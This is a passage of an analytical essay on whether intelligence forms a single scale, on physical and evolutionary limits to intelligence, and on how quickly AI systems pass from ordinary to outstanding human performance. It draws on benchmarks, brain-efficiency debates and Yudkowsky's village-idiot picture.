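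He bases the prediction on an engineering rule that a designer can't optimise everything at once. A mind that does everything would be like a Swiss army knife, adequate at many jobs but worse at each than a specialised tool. This is close to Tooby's law that a program good at one thing is bad at others. But the rule applies to designs with the same resources. A machine with far more memory and computing power than a brain could compromise on many things and still outperform a person at every job.

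Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) give a more careful version of the objection in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. They accept that some systems can achieve more goals in more environments than others, but deny that anyone can reduce this to one number without making arbitrary choices. You would have to divide all thinking into types of task, decide how much each type matters, score the system on each, and combine the scores. If one model gives a system an intelligence of 3.56, another equally plausible model will give a very different figure.

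Using people as the standard doesn't solve this. Apes presumably have general intelligence even though they are bad at spelling, and people can't calculate a hundred digits of pi in their heads or detect electric fields in water. IQ tests don't solve it either. A high score may go along with other abilities in humans, but language models already score above the human average, and that doesn't show they have those other abilities.

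Chilson and Schwitzgebel call human thinking "familiar intelligence" and expect AI to have "strange intelligence", with superhuman abilities alongside surprising failures, sometimes within the same subject. They give the example of image-recognition programs, which can misidentify a picture they previously recognised after researchers change it too slightly for people to notice. Later experiments found that the programs were responding consistently to real features of the images that people can't see, though critics had taken the mistakes as proof that such programs understand nothing. People also have blind spots, such as optical illusions, but we don't treat those as evidence that humans lack general intelligence.

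They also think that an AI with a mix of superhuman strengths and subhuman weaknesses is much more likely than one that beats us at almost everything, because AI is built so differently from us that people will probably keep some advantages. This is the weakest part of their argument. A different design makes it likely that a machine's abilities will be uneven, but uneven abilities can still all be above the human level.

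### Physics and laundry

Current AI systems are uneven. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished research calculations from theoretical physicists. A typical one would take a world expert about a day or less, and experts in neighbouring specialties much longer. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, working alone with web search and code execution, got 49 right at an average cost of under $3. Several of its answers looked wrong until the experts found errors in their own solutions.

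In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis gave nine language models control of a simulated humanoid. Each model had five practice attempts at each of ten tasks, then tried each task in ten new scenes with the notes and code it had written during practice. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts. It succeeded every time at playing a tune on a toy piano, adding numbers on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart that arrived on a conveyor. But the nine models together got only five dishes into the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and none finished an attempt with any laundry in the washing machine, a task most people would find easy.

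The robot result came from a newer model than the physics result. GPT-6 Astra, which solved the physics problems, came sixth in the robot test with 46.1 points out of 100, counting partial credit, according to the scores in Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46 of the physics problems, three fewer than GPT-6 Astra, but scored 48.2 in the robot test, about two points more. GPT-6 Astra comes out ahead if the tests count equally, but Opus does if the robot test gets more than about three quarters of the weight. Both gaps are small enough to be chance, since each model attempted the physics problems only once under each set of conditions, but the comparison is a real example of the toy case.

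A clearer example comes from RoboDojo, a robot test with 42 simulated tasks. GPT-6 Astra briefly led the table, ahead of models designed specifically for robots. *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs*, from Understanding Robots, reports that Astra was excellent at tasks that needed some book learning, such as arranging number tiles to form the largest possible number, but poor at precise movements. The specialised models had the opposite pattern. Adding a couple more precision tasks could have put a different model first.

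Differences in machines' scores may also partly reflect their tools rather than their intelligence. In the humanoid test, a separate controller kept the robot balanced. Anthropic found in its own robot experiments that language models mostly fail when they have to drive the joints themselves, but can complete real tasks when they supervise a controller that already handles movement. Laurente-Ticong describes an experiment in which Astra had to stand three bottles upright with physical robot arms. It succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts with the original control software. With better software, the same model succeeded in all 10, and its typical time fell from about 17 minutes to 4.

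The physics results count against Kelly's engineering rule. The 50 problems cover eleven areas, and Chandra and colleagues don't believe any physicist has the expertise to attempt more than a fraction of them. One general system solved nearly all of them, as accurately as the specialists. The evidence from robotics is more mixed, since the specialised models in RoboDojo were still better at precise work. But Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) ranks two language models at the top of its overall index, ahead of every dedicated robot controller. Playground sells robot evaluations, so it benefits if the field looks exciting. By its figures, the best system's relative capability rose more than ninefold in the three months to November 2026, after rising 2.4-fold in the whole year before. Performance on precision tasks, which had shown no measurable progress in that year, also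 began to improve quickly.

The unevenness within physics could last longer. A calculation with a checkable answer comes late in research, after somebody has built a theory, asked a good question about it and worked out what to calculate. In the experience of Chandra and colleagues, current systems lack "taste": when asked to propose new problems, they concentrate on details that physicists find dull, and when a problem is too hard, they are bad at switching to an easier one that is just as interesting. Chandra and colleagues had no way to measure this, and they do not predict whether it will continue.

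### The chimpanzee reply

Yudkowsky and Soares agree that intelligence isn't a single quantity. In *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, another part of the online supplement to their book, they also grant that abilities can run into bottlenecks and that greater intelligence may not always bring greater power. They answer that animal intelligence isn't a single quantity either, yet humans are far ahead of chimpanzees. Human minds have many limitations, but people still went to the moon. They argue that a machine could also have limitations and still be as far ahead of us as we are of chimpanzees.

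The computer scientist Stuart Russell makes the point against Kelly in IEEE Spectrum's *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*. Chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than humans, even for sequences of digits. By Kelly's reasoning, calling humans smarter than chimpanzees would be meaningless, which Russell calls "cold comfort" to the chimpanzees.

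This reply works because, when two parties want incompatible things, the abilities that matter are the ones that help decide the outcome. There may be no correct answer to how much memory for digits matters in general, but it does very little to help chimpanzees stop people from cutting down a forest. A large enough advantage in the abilities that do help decide the outcome makes the rest irrelevant.

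The comparison with chimpanzees is less helpful for predicting which abilities will matter. We know only in hindsight that language, planning and cooperation gave humans the advantage. Humans also had good hands, and they didn't need chimpanzees to do anything for them. A machine that is brilliant at physics but can't load a dishwasher depends on people to build its hardware and keep its power on. It might get round this by paying people, persuading them or designing better robots, but if it couldn't, the weakness might be decisive. So Yudkowsky and Soares are right that a machine needn't be better at everything to have a decisive advantage, but whether a particular machine has one depends on whether it can get round its worst weaknesses.

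### What the argument loses without a scale

Good's argument doesn't need a general scale of intelligence, because it only requires machines to be skilled at AI research. People can measure that skill more directly, for example by how much faster a project goes with a machine's help. But AI research takes a mixture of abilities. If machines become superb at writing code and running experiments but remain poor at choosing what to investigate, the lack of taste that Chandra and colleagues found could slow the whole process.

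The argument does lose its most familiar picture, a curve of intelligence that rises slowly to the human level and then shoots past it. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that intelligence can't grow exponentially if minds have no order on the vertical axis. Even an agreed order wouldn't be enough to draw the curve, because an order doesn't measure how far apart minds are. Chess ratings, for instance, put players in order on a logarithmic scale, so the same progress can look steady or explosive depending on whether you plot the rating or the odds of winning. A forecast that machines will become "a thousand times smarter" has no definite meaning until somebody specifies which quantity will be a thousand times greater. Forecasts about the speed of research, the cost of solving a given problem or the length of task a machine can finish don't have this problem.

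"Human-level AI" also becomes less useful as a milestone. If machines pass people at different abilities in different decades, there may never be a system that roughly matches a person in every ability. Chilson and Schwitzgebel take this point from the philosopher Susan Schneider, who warns that anyone who doesn't expect superintelligence until AI acts just like us could be caught off guard. A machine might be far better than everyone at physics for years before it could do laundry as well as a person.

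Without a single scale, the claim that intelligence could go beyond the human level can be restated, with only a small change, as the claim that a machine could be at least as good as people at nearly everything that matters and far better at much of it. This is almost exactly how Bostrom and others define superintelligence. Deciding what matters, and what counts as nearly all of it, still takes some judgement, but much less than ranking all minds would. Humans may also be close to the limit for some abilities and enormously far from it for others.

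## Is human intelligence close to a limit?

The best-known reason for thinking that humans are far from the limit of possible intelligence is that civilisation arose very soon, by evolutionary standards, after a species appeared that could build one.

### The evolutionary argument

Suppose a species needs some minimum level of intelligence to start a civilisation. Natural selection raises intelligence slowly. Our ancestors' brains roughly tripled in size over about three million years. Civilisation develops much faster. People went from the first farms to nuclear reactors in about 10,000 years, which gave selection little time to improve the brain. So the first species to reach the minimum will build its civilisation while its intelligence is still only slightly above that level.

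The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew this conclusion in *Superintelligence* (2014), writing that humans are probably "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization" (quoted on organism.earth). He thought we filled that niche because we got there first, and he saw no reason to think we are especially well adapted to it.

The argument assumes that a lack of intelligence held civilisation back. But *Homo sapiens* existed for about 300,000 years before anyone farmed, and for most of that time people had brains about as large as ours. If they were already intelligent enough, something else caused the delay, perhaps the ice-age climate or the slow accumulation of skills. Even so, 300,000 years is only a tenth of the time the brain took to triple in size, so we can still conclude, more loosely, that humans are probably near the bottom of the range of minds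 that can build a civilisation.

We can't infer from this how intelligent a mind can be. If you know only that a student barely passed an exam, you don't know how many marks were available above the pass mark. The minimum intelligence needed for civilisation might happen to be close to the maximum possible for any mind.

Philosophy Now's *We're as Smart as the Universe Gets* argues for a ceiling of this kind. Drawing on the biologist John Maynard Smith, it claims that human intelligence came from a sudden break, the arrival of language, and could not have developed gradually from ordinary primate cleverness. After that, it argues, natural selection cannot act on any further intelligence, so no species will become smarter than us, however long it evolves. If the article is right about selection, its argument supports Bostrom's. A process that stops improving minds once they can talk would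 leave them near that threshold, and not necessarily near the highest intelligence possible. Engineers could continue from there, because they can select for whatever they like.

### What holds brains back

If greater intelligence was possible, why didn't evolution produce it? In *The Wisdom of Nature* (2008), Bostrom and his Oxford colleague Anders Sandberg think a proposed improvement to the human body is plausible only if there is a good explanation for why it hasn't already evolved. They describe three kinds of explanation: conditions may have changed since our ancestors' time, we may value something that selection did not favour, or evolution may have lacked a tool or material that we have.

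Food supply and childbirth limited the size of the human brain as it evolved. The brain makes up 2% of the body's mass but uses about 20% of its energy, and about 60% in newborns, which was a serious disadvantage when food was scarce. The birth canal limited the size of a baby's head, and walking upright limited the width of the birth canal. The brain could have grown for longer after birth, but a longer period of helplessness was dangerous on the savannah. Plentiful food and caesarean sections have since loosened all these constraints. However, Bostrom and Sandberg cite a correlation of only about 0.33 between brain size and cognitive ability, which means that size accounts for about 11% of the variation in ability between people.

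Larger brains also have a wiring problem, as Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence* explains. Signals have farther to travel. Thicker axons, the fibres that carry signals between neurons, would speed them up, but doubling an axon's width doubles its energy use and makes the signal only about 40% faster. Packing neurons closer together would shorten the distances, but it requires thinner axons, which are noisier. A neuron's signals depend on ion channels, protein valves that heat alone can open. An axon less than about 150 to 200 nanometres thick has so few channels that a single accidental opening can set off a false signal. The brain's thinnest axons probably already produce about six false signals a second, and slightly thinner ones would produce more than 100.

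Evolution did produce one large improvement in primates, whose neurons mostly stay small as the brain gets bigger. In most other mammals, the neurons grow too. A human brain has about 100 billion neurons and weighs 1.4 kilograms, whereas a rodent brain with as many would weigh 45 kilograms. But evolution could only modify the neuron, not replace it with a new design. The neurobiologist Heinrich Reichert compares this to building a battleship out of modified aeroplane parts.

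Scientific American also reports some evidence that this design has little room left to improve. The brains of honeybees, octopuses, crows and mammals look nothing alike, yet the circuits they use for vision, smell and navigation have the same basic arrangement. When separate lineages converge like this, the shared solution is often a mature one. Simon Laughlin, the Cambridge neuroscientist who worked out the limits on axons, expects diminishing returns and doubts that brains face a hard limit like the speed of light.

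These limits apply to neurons in an animal that has to be born and find food. They explain why evolution stopped roughly where it did without implying a general ceiling on intelligence. MIRI's *The Problem* points out that giving an AI ten times as much computing power sometimes only requires connecting ten times as many GPUs, the chips that run most AI systems. That may be difficult, but it is easier than evolving a wider birth canal. It is less clear how much intelligence the extra chips would add, since artificial networks also have steep diminishing returns.

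### Brains or culture

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich instead gives most of the credit for human success to cumulative culture, in which each generation copies what earlier generations learned and adds a little (*The Secret of Our Success*, 2015). *Limits to Learning*, a forum post that applies Henrich's ideas to AI, gives several examples. Arctic explorers starved because they didn't know what the Inuit knew about building igloos, hunting the local animals and making suitable clothes. The Romans used clumsy numerals for many generations without inventing anything like ours, which reached Europe through translations of Arabic books. Children learn to count to a hundred so easily that it seems natural, but hardly any of us would have invented counting.

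The post goes too far when it concludes that the difference in individual intelligence between humans and chimpanzees is "small to none", and that what sets us apart is an inborn drive to imitate. It lists larger brains among the ways human bodies adapted to culture, so the individual brain must have changed too. And when psychologists raised chimpanzees in human homes in the twentieth century, the animals had plenty to imitate, but none came close to a child's command of language.

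But if the post is right, a brain barely better than a chimpanzee's was enough to reach the moon, given enough accumulated knowledge. Evolution would hardly have begun to improve that brain, which would leave more room for intelligence above the human level. So although culture is a rival to Bostrom's explanation of how civilisation started, it isn't a reason to think that humans are near the limit.

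Culture is a better objection to the idea that one brilliant machine could quickly leave everyone behind. If knowledge comes from many people trying things and keeping what works, a machine would need to get its new knowledge in the same way. *Limits to Learning* accepts that machines can be more intelligent than humans, but argues that a lack of data would hold back any individual. AlphaGo Zero generated its own data by playing millions of games of Go against itself, but nobody can simulate the whole world as easily. Given the post's choice between an IQ of 200 and immediate access to every research paper of the next fifty years, most researchers would probably take the papers.

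Machines are very good at the copying part of culture, though. A language model starts with far more written knowledge than anyone could read in a lifetime. A human expert's skills die with the expert unless someone spends years learning them, but a company can copy a trained network in minutes. If one copy learned something useful, the others might not have to learn it again. Machines would still have to run experiments, but they could build their own culture much faster than people can.

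### Is the brain as efficient as physics allows?

Some researchers think the brain is already close to a physical limit on energy efficiency. The physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information must use a minimum amount of energy:

E = kT ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature in kelvin. At room temperature this comes to about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so one joule could pay for about 3.5 × 10²⁰ erasures.

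Estimates of how close the brain comes to this limit vary widely. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) estimates that the brain performs between 5 × 10¹³ and 5 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule, which would make it roughly a million times less efficient than the limit allows. *Highly energy-efficient information-handling dynamics of the brain* calculates that the brain needs at least 2.37 watts. Since it uses about 3 watts for computing and communication, it would already be 79% efficient.

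The two estimates count different things. Landauer's limit depends on how many bits a system erases, and nobody knows how many the brain needs to erase. The 79% figure comes from a model in which each new stretch of electrical signal erases the one before, so every detail of the signal counts as information. Most of that detail may be useless. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel* (2020), Riedel, a physicist, gives the example of a signal to kick your leg. A few bits can specify how far the muscle should move, but the nerves use far more energy than Landauer's limit requires for those bits. Riedel thinks it very unlikely that the brain's computation is anywhere near the limit. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), Wolpert makes a similar point about the complicated machinery a neuron uses to send one bit along an axon.

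The figure of a million is probably too high, however, because it compares the brain's arithmetic operations with erasures of single bits, and one multiplication can involve erasing many bits. Correcting for this might lower the figure by a factor of ten or more, which would still leave much room for improvement.

In *Brain Efficiency* (2022), Jacob Cannell proposed a stricter limit for computers that use ordinary wires and don't recover energy. A reliable bit needs about 1 electronvolt, some 50 times Landauer's minimum. Wires lose energy over every nanometre. A synapse, the junction between two neurons, does something like an 8-bit multiplication with an analogue signal, which takes about 100,000 charged particles. After adding up these energy uses, Cannell concluded that the brain is probably within about a factor of ten of the limit for its size.

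If Cannell is right that the brain is near the practical limits, engineers will use up most of the possible hardware improvement just by matching it, which leaves less for an intelligence explosion to add. If the brain fell a million times short of those limits, hardware could still improve a millionfold after machines reached the human level. Cannell reckoned that this would take about two decades at the usual rate of progress, which an intelligence explosion could shorten considerably.

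*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* replies that thermodynamics doesn't require any of the extra energy use that Cannell describes. A computer can recover most of the energy that represents a bit, however reliable the bit is. In principle, a digital 8-bit multiplication needs less than 0.32 electronvolts, compared with about 6,000 for Cannell's analogue version. Moving a bit doesn't have to use energy either. For example, a hard drive drifting through space can carry its data any distance without using any.

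The critics did well in a small prize contest on Cannell's claims. According to *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony*, a participant writing as spxtr calculated that a 100-metre commercial coaxial cable loses about 0.05 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, roughly 1/200 of Cannell's supposed minimum of 10. The cable is too big to fit on a chip, but a true physical minimum would apply to it too. The organiser, who had once given a talk supporting Cannell's view, became much more sceptical and decided that Cannell's model of wires was probably invalid.

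Cannell replied that he had meant only conventional computers, and agreed that he should say so more carefully. He may be roughly right about those. But his limit is on computation per joule, and a machine can use more energy than a brain does. According to *Information thermodynamics* (2024), the human brain uses 10 to 20 watts, while a supercomputer built to simulate brain tissue realistically used about 400,000. A critic quoted in *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency* thought energy efficiency wasn't worth arguing about, even if a machine as capable as a person needed 1,000 times the brain's power. That would be about 20 kilowatts, which costs $2 an hour at ten cents per kilowatt-hour.

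The dispute is therefore mostly about how few resources intelligence needs and how quickly hardware could improve. It matters less for how intelligent a machine could become, and it leaves out software. Cannell believes that the brain's algorithms are also close to the best possible, but he admits that this argument is softer and harder to quantify.

### A year of thought in 53 minutes

Speed is the advantage of machines that is easiest to estimate. In *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, another part of their online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares compare transistors with neurons. A transistor can switch about a billion times a second, and they say that even the fastest neurons fire only about a hundred times a second. They then suppose that a machine needs 1,000 transistor operations, one after another, to do the work of one neural spike:

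1,000,000,000 ÷ (100 × 1,000) = 10,000

A mind running 10,000 times faster than ours would do a year of thinking in about 53 minutes, and a century's worth in under four days. Bostrom writes in *Superintelligence* that a simulated brain running at this speed could write a PhD thesis in an afternoon.

The allowance of 1,000 steps covers changes in a spike's strength as it travels, each of which depends on the one before. Only steps that must happen in sequence count, because extra transistors can do everything else at the same time. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they leave out the calculation that decides whether the neuron fires. They know of no agreed figure for how many sequential steps that calculation needs, but they would be surprised if it were well over a thousand, since biology tends to do things in parallel. A larger number of steps would reduce the advantage in proportion.

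| Steps in sequence per spike | Speed compared with a human | Time for a year of human thought |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10,000 times | 53 minutes |
| 10,000 | 1,000 times | 8.8 hours |
| 100,000 | 100 times | 3.7 days |
| 10,000,000 | the same | 1 year |

The firing rate is uncertain as well. Cannell puts the maximum at about 1,000 spikes a second, which would also cut the speed advantage to 1,000 times. The argument holds despite errors of this size, because even a machine that thought 100 times faster than people would be extraordinary.

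The hardware to run a brain-like mind this fast doesn't exist yet. Cannell estimated that a brain-like machine would use about 10 watts at the brain's own speed, and that its power use would rise in proportion to its speed. At 10,000 times the speed it would need about 100 kilowatts, which is affordable. Memory is the harder problem. Cannell estimated that one GPU from 2021 could do the arithmetic for a network the size of a brain, but had less than a thousandth of the memory needed to hold it. Storing the network would take about 1,000 GPUs, which could then run about 1,000 copies of it at brain speed. So this hardware is better at running many minds at once than at running one mind very fast, and many minds can't replace a fast one on work where each step depends on the last.

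Even if the estimate were exact, it would show only that a machine could have the same thoughts sooner. Vinge's dog, thinking at enormous speed, might still never reach a human insight. Speed would help a machine learn from books, but it wouldn't make new evidence arrive any faster. To a biologist who thinks 10,000 times faster than normal, waiting a day for cells to grow would feel like waiting 27 years. She could plan the experiment very well and consider every possible result in advance, but she would still have to wait for the cells to grow to learn the answer.

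### Is there anything above a universal mind?

The physicist David Deutsch denies that there is a higher kind of mind for machines to reach. He starts from a result in computer science that a computer with a few basic operations and enough memory is universal, meaning it can run any program that any other computer can run. A person with a pencil and plenty of paper can also follow any program, one step at a time.

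In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), Deutsch makes a similar claim about understanding. He calls people "universal explainers", able in principle to create and understand any explanation that any mind could. On this view, our ancestors made the one jump that matters, from a limited mind to a universal one. A machine might think faster or remember more, but those are differences of degree that people can make up for with better tools. The podcast DYEL's notes for its episode *Ted Chiang's Understand* raise the question of whether, if this is true, the dumbest person you know could really make new discoveries in quantum physics.

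Deutsch may be right that humans could in principle grasp any idea. Nobody has produced a counterexample, and it is hard to see how anyone could. But "in principle" allows unlimited time and memory, which real minds don't have. If you carried out one step of a program every second, day and night, for fifty years, you would complete about 1.6 billion steps. A chip performing a billion steps a second would finish them in under two seconds. You could not do the chip's job, even though you could run any program it can if you had enough time and memory.

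You can store as much as you like on paper, but you can still hold only a few items in mind at once, so you may never notice that a fact on page 12 contradicts one on page 9,000. A machine with a much larger working memory could compare them directly.

Search is the most serious problem for Deutsch's argument. Being able to follow any proof is very different from being able to find one. If a proof depends on 1,000 yes-or-no choices, there are about 10³⁰¹ ways to make them, and no computer anyone could build could try them all. Finding the proof takes good judgement about where to look, and minds can differ enormously in this even if they are all universal. Many students now learn general relativity, for example, but almost nobody could have discovered it. People differ this much even if the village idiot and Einstein are close together on Yudkowsky's scale of all possible minds.

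### Proofs that people had not found

In November 2026, AI systems solved two problems that human researchers had failed to solve for decades. The first was VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic version of the famous P versus NP problem that had been open since the late 1970s. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson discussed it that month in a blog post called *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. Anthropic released an AI-written proof on 23 November, and OpenAI released another soon afterwards. Both proofs have versions that a computer can check.

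The permanent of a square grid of numbers is a sum of products. To get each product, you choose one number from each row, with no two in the same column, and multiply them together. You do this in every possible way and add up the results. For a grid with *a* and *b* in the top row and *c* and *d* in the bottom row, the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. The determinant is the same sum with half the products subtracted instead of added, so here it is *ad* − *bc*. For a 20-by-20 grid, there are about 2.4 billion billion products. A shortcut gives the determinant in only a few thousand steps, but mathematicians suspected that the permanent has no comparable shortcut. The new proofs confirm this by showing that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the permanent must grow faster than any fixed power of the grid's size.

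The second problem was how fast anyone can multiply two large matrices, or grids of numbers. The method taught in schools takes about n³ operations for matrices with n rows and n columns. Decades of work had reduced the exponent from 3 to about 2.37, and many researchers expected it to reach 2 eventually. Andreas Maier described the answer in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (November 2026). In October, OpenAI published an AI-generated method with an exponent of 9/4, or 2.25, and outside researchers have since proved independently that it works. In November, OpenAI released a proof that no method can have a lower exponent.

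If n is a million and we ignore constant factors, the new method needs about a fifth as many operations as the old record. An exponent of 2 would have cut the number by a further factor of about 30, but we now know that improvement is impossible.

These results are direct evidence that human mathematicians were not at the limit of what intelligence can achieve. People had understood both questions for decades without answering them, and machines found the answers. But the results don't show that the machines have the higher kind of mind whose existence Deutsch denies. Human experts can study the arguments, which build on earlier human work. Mathematics also suits machines unusually well, because a computer can check whether a proof is correct. Ord points out that much of AI's recent progress comes from training on tasks with checkable answers, and that performance may level off where answers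 can't be checked.

Both results also limit machines. A superintelligence could not find a largest prime number or a fast way to calculate permanents by addition and multiplication, because neither exists.

### Where the ceilings might be

People sometimes assume that an intelligence explosion would continue until it reached the limits of intelligence itself, and then describe the result as if it were all-knowing or perfectly rational. Ord thinks it could stop well short of that, and that different explosions might stop at different levels. He lists six kinds of ceiling:

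- The limits of intelligence itself. Even a perfect reasoner would have to do experiments, could lose a game that was unfair from the start, and could not predict everything. In a chaotic system such as the weather, small errors grow quickly. If they double every day, measurements a thousand times more accurate extend a forecast by only ten days.
- The limits of intelligence for a given amount of resources. The solar system has one star, out of about 200 billion in the galaxy. If a mind that used the whole galaxy would be smarter than one that used a single star, it would still take a very long time to build.
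- The limits of a type of hardware. The best possible silicon chip may fall far below what physics allows. Cannell estimated that GPUs in 2021 were already within a factor of 10 to 100 of the practical limit for conventional designs, so this ceiling could be fairly near even if physics leaves much more room.
- The limits of a type of algorithm. Even the best possible neural network may be far less intelligent than some other program that uses the same amount of computation.
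- The limits of training data. Much of what people know has never been written down, including physical skills and the background to particular situations. A machine could be very intelligent in general and still have no way to learn some of these things.
- Earlier limits that come from the starting point. The first AI to improve itself might have some flaw that it can't find or fix, and progress could stall before it reached any of the other ceilings.

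## How quickly do machines pass from ordinary to outstanding human performance?

Many readers have drawn conclusions from one picture by Yudkowsky about two separate questions: how much room there is above the human level, and how fast machines would get there.

### The village idiot and Einstein

In his 2008 essay *My Childhood Role Model*, on Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky drew intelligence as a long line, with the mouse, the chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein all near the left end. The village idiot and Einstein are close together on this line, whereas in everyday life people think of them as opposite ends of the scale. Far to the right, he imagined minds such as a "Jupiter brain", which would be the size of a planet.

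Yudkowsky's reason was that human brains share a design. Einstein and the village idiot both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and differ genetically by at most some small "engine tweaks". Human brains are clearly more like one another than like a chimpanzee's, though this list is weak evidence for that, since chimpanzees have all three parts too. When the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the picture at a conference in 2006, he objected that Einstein belonged far off to the right. Yudkowsky was speechless. He thought it amazing that Einstein could do physics at all with a brain adapted to hunting deer and arguing over the meat.

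The line has no units or dates. Yudkowsky was measuring distance "in the space of brain designs", and his main point was that differences between people are tiny compared with what lies above them. The evolutionary and physical arguments that there is room for intelligence above the human level don't depend on the line.

The essay doesn't claim that a machine as clever as the village idiot would overtake Einstein almost at once, though many people also took the picture as that forecast. The forecast follows from the picture only if a small difference in design takes little engineering, and little engineering takes little time. Either assumption can be false. For example, a program with one wrong character is almost identical to the correct program, but a programmer may need a week to find the mistake. Still, the misreading was natural, because in the debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky predicted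 that an AI's abilities would at some point rise sharply within weeks or hours.

### Decades to cross the board games

Chess players have Elo ratings, which run from about 800 for a beginner to 2800 for a world champion. According to *The range of human intelligence*, by the forecasting project AI Impacts, chess programs took roughly 40 years to climb from 1300 to 2800. By the rating formula, a player 400 points ahead should score ten points for every one the opponent scores, and a player 1,500 points ahead should score about 5,600. The programs gained an average of about 38 points a year, so each year's program would have scored only about 55% against the previous year's.

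Other games were similar. Go programs took around 25 years to cover most of the human range. In checkers, a program could challenge a respectable amateur in 1952, but none beat the second-highest-rated player in history until 1994. Progress was quickest in the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, where IBM's Watson took two or three years to go from the lower end of champion level to beating the best champions. AI Impacts guesses that the whole range from beginner to champion would have taken at least a decade.

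These are good reasons to reject the forecast for narrow systems, though nearly all of them come from board games. The speed of the crossing also depends on whether you time the machine's training or the research behind it. AlphaGo Zero crossed the human range in Go in three days, but researchers had needed decades to find its method. A forecaster who expects people to keep making the discoveries should use the decades. If machines take over the research, past progress is a less reliable guide, and AI Impacts accepts that recursive self-improvement could make the crossing much faster.

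### What differences between people tell us

Machines might take a long time to cross the range of human ability if that range is wide, as AI Impacts thinks it is. The physicist William Shockley reported in 1957 that the top researchers in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive. In one year's Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for university students, a third of the entrants scored zero and someone scored 100.

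Fairly small differences in skill can produce large differences in results. Suppose a proof has ten steps, and a mistake in any of them ruins it. Someone who gets each step right 95% of the time will finish about 60% of such proofs, while someone who gets each step right 80% of the time will finish about 11%. The better mathematician finishes more than five times as many proofs, even though the two are close in how often they get a single step right. So the size of the gap between ordinary and outstanding performance depends partly on what we measure.

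Variation in human ability is also weak evidence of how hard it is to improve a mind. Children are born with new mutations, some of which harm the brain, and natural selection takes time to remove them. People therefore carry different sets of small faults and differ in ability. How much they differ depends on how often mutations occur, how much damage they do and how strongly selection acts against them. None of these determines how hard it would be to design a better brain. Similarly, one car may be much slower than another of the same model because its fuel line is blocked. A mechanic can clear the blockage in an hour, but this doesn't help anyone design a faster car.

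This caution means that Yudkowsky can't infer a quick crossing from the similarity of human brains, and his critics can't infer a slow one from the gap between the best and worst Putnam scores. The crossing times are better evidence because they are measurements of machines.

### Yudkowsky's concession

In 2025, a user of the social network X wrote that the biggest lesson of the last few years was that the picture had been completely wrong. Yudkowsky agreed that he had underestimated the distance, at least partly out of "youthful idealism". He later confirmed that he meant the time a machine would take to go from seeming like a village idiot to seeming like Einstein. He wasn't retracting anything he had said about how far intelligence could exceed Einstein's.

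He also defended himself, arguing that he had won one of the few clear bets his peers made against him and that the period in question was less than 7% of AI's 75-year history. AI had arguably not reached even the village idiot's level until GPT-4o or o1, which OpenAI released in 2024.

Seven per cent of 75 years is about five years, which is short on the scale of history but very long for anyone who had expected machines to go from ordinary to outstanding human performance in weeks. The figure depends on where you start counting, since only about a year had passed since GPT-4o, and nobody thought machines had reached Einstein's level yet.

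Measuring in years also favors Yudkowsky's argument, because developers put far more effort into each recent year than into an early one. Between 2020 and early 2024, they scaled up basic language models more than 10,000-fold, according to *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025). Recent years therefore account for much more than 7% of the distance between two minds, if distance means the effort needed to get from one to the other. But calendar years are the right measure of how long people have to prepare, and a few years is not much time.

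### Why did it take years?

The people who discussed Yudkowsky's concession had several explanations, and they lead to different forecasts.

One explanation for the slowdown is that language models learn by imitating human writing. The internet holds an enormous amount of ordinary writing but far less work by geniuses, so training quickly brings a model to roughly ordinary human performance. After that, human researchers have to find each further improvement. On this view the delay comes from the training method, and a method that didn't rely on imitation could pass human level without slowing, as AlphaGo Zero did in Go. Critics replied that there was no slowdown to explain, because the length of task that models could complete had grown at least as fast since GPT-4 as before it.

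Another explanation is that the models know a great deal but learn poorly. A person improves far more from a thousand games of chess than a program does, but the program can make up for this by playing millions, and a language model can do the same by training on a vast amount of text, including many worked examples. If extra knowledge raises performance only gradually, such a system will improve slowly through the human range. A machine that knew this much and also learned as well as people do might cross the rest of the range very quickly. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives some support to this view, reporting that reasoning models do well where their training covers the subject and a computer can check the answers, whereas human reasoning isn't tied to knowledge of a subject in this way. The comparison with chess players is weaker evidence than it seems, though, because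 researchers have had little reason to make programs learn from few games when a program can play against itself at almost no cost.

Or the human range may be wide, as Hofstadter thought. In that case any method would take a long time to cross it, including one that machines invented. The board games fit this explanation best, since the older chess programs didn't imitate human writing and contained little knowledge.

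All three explanations could be partly true. The knowledge explanation is the easiest to test, because researchers can give models problems where knowledge is little help.

### Puzzles that need little knowledge

In 2019, the AI researcher François Chollet designed such a test, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. A hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second (for example, every object falls to the bottom). The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles require only basic ideas such as objects, counting and symmetry, and each has a different rule.

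The best program scored 20% in 2020, and the record had risen to only about 34% by early 2024, even though language models had grown 10,000-fold. At the end of that year, a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 76%, or 88% when it used much more computation. Unlike earlier language models, it reasoned at length before answering, and this new method closed most of the remaining gap within months.

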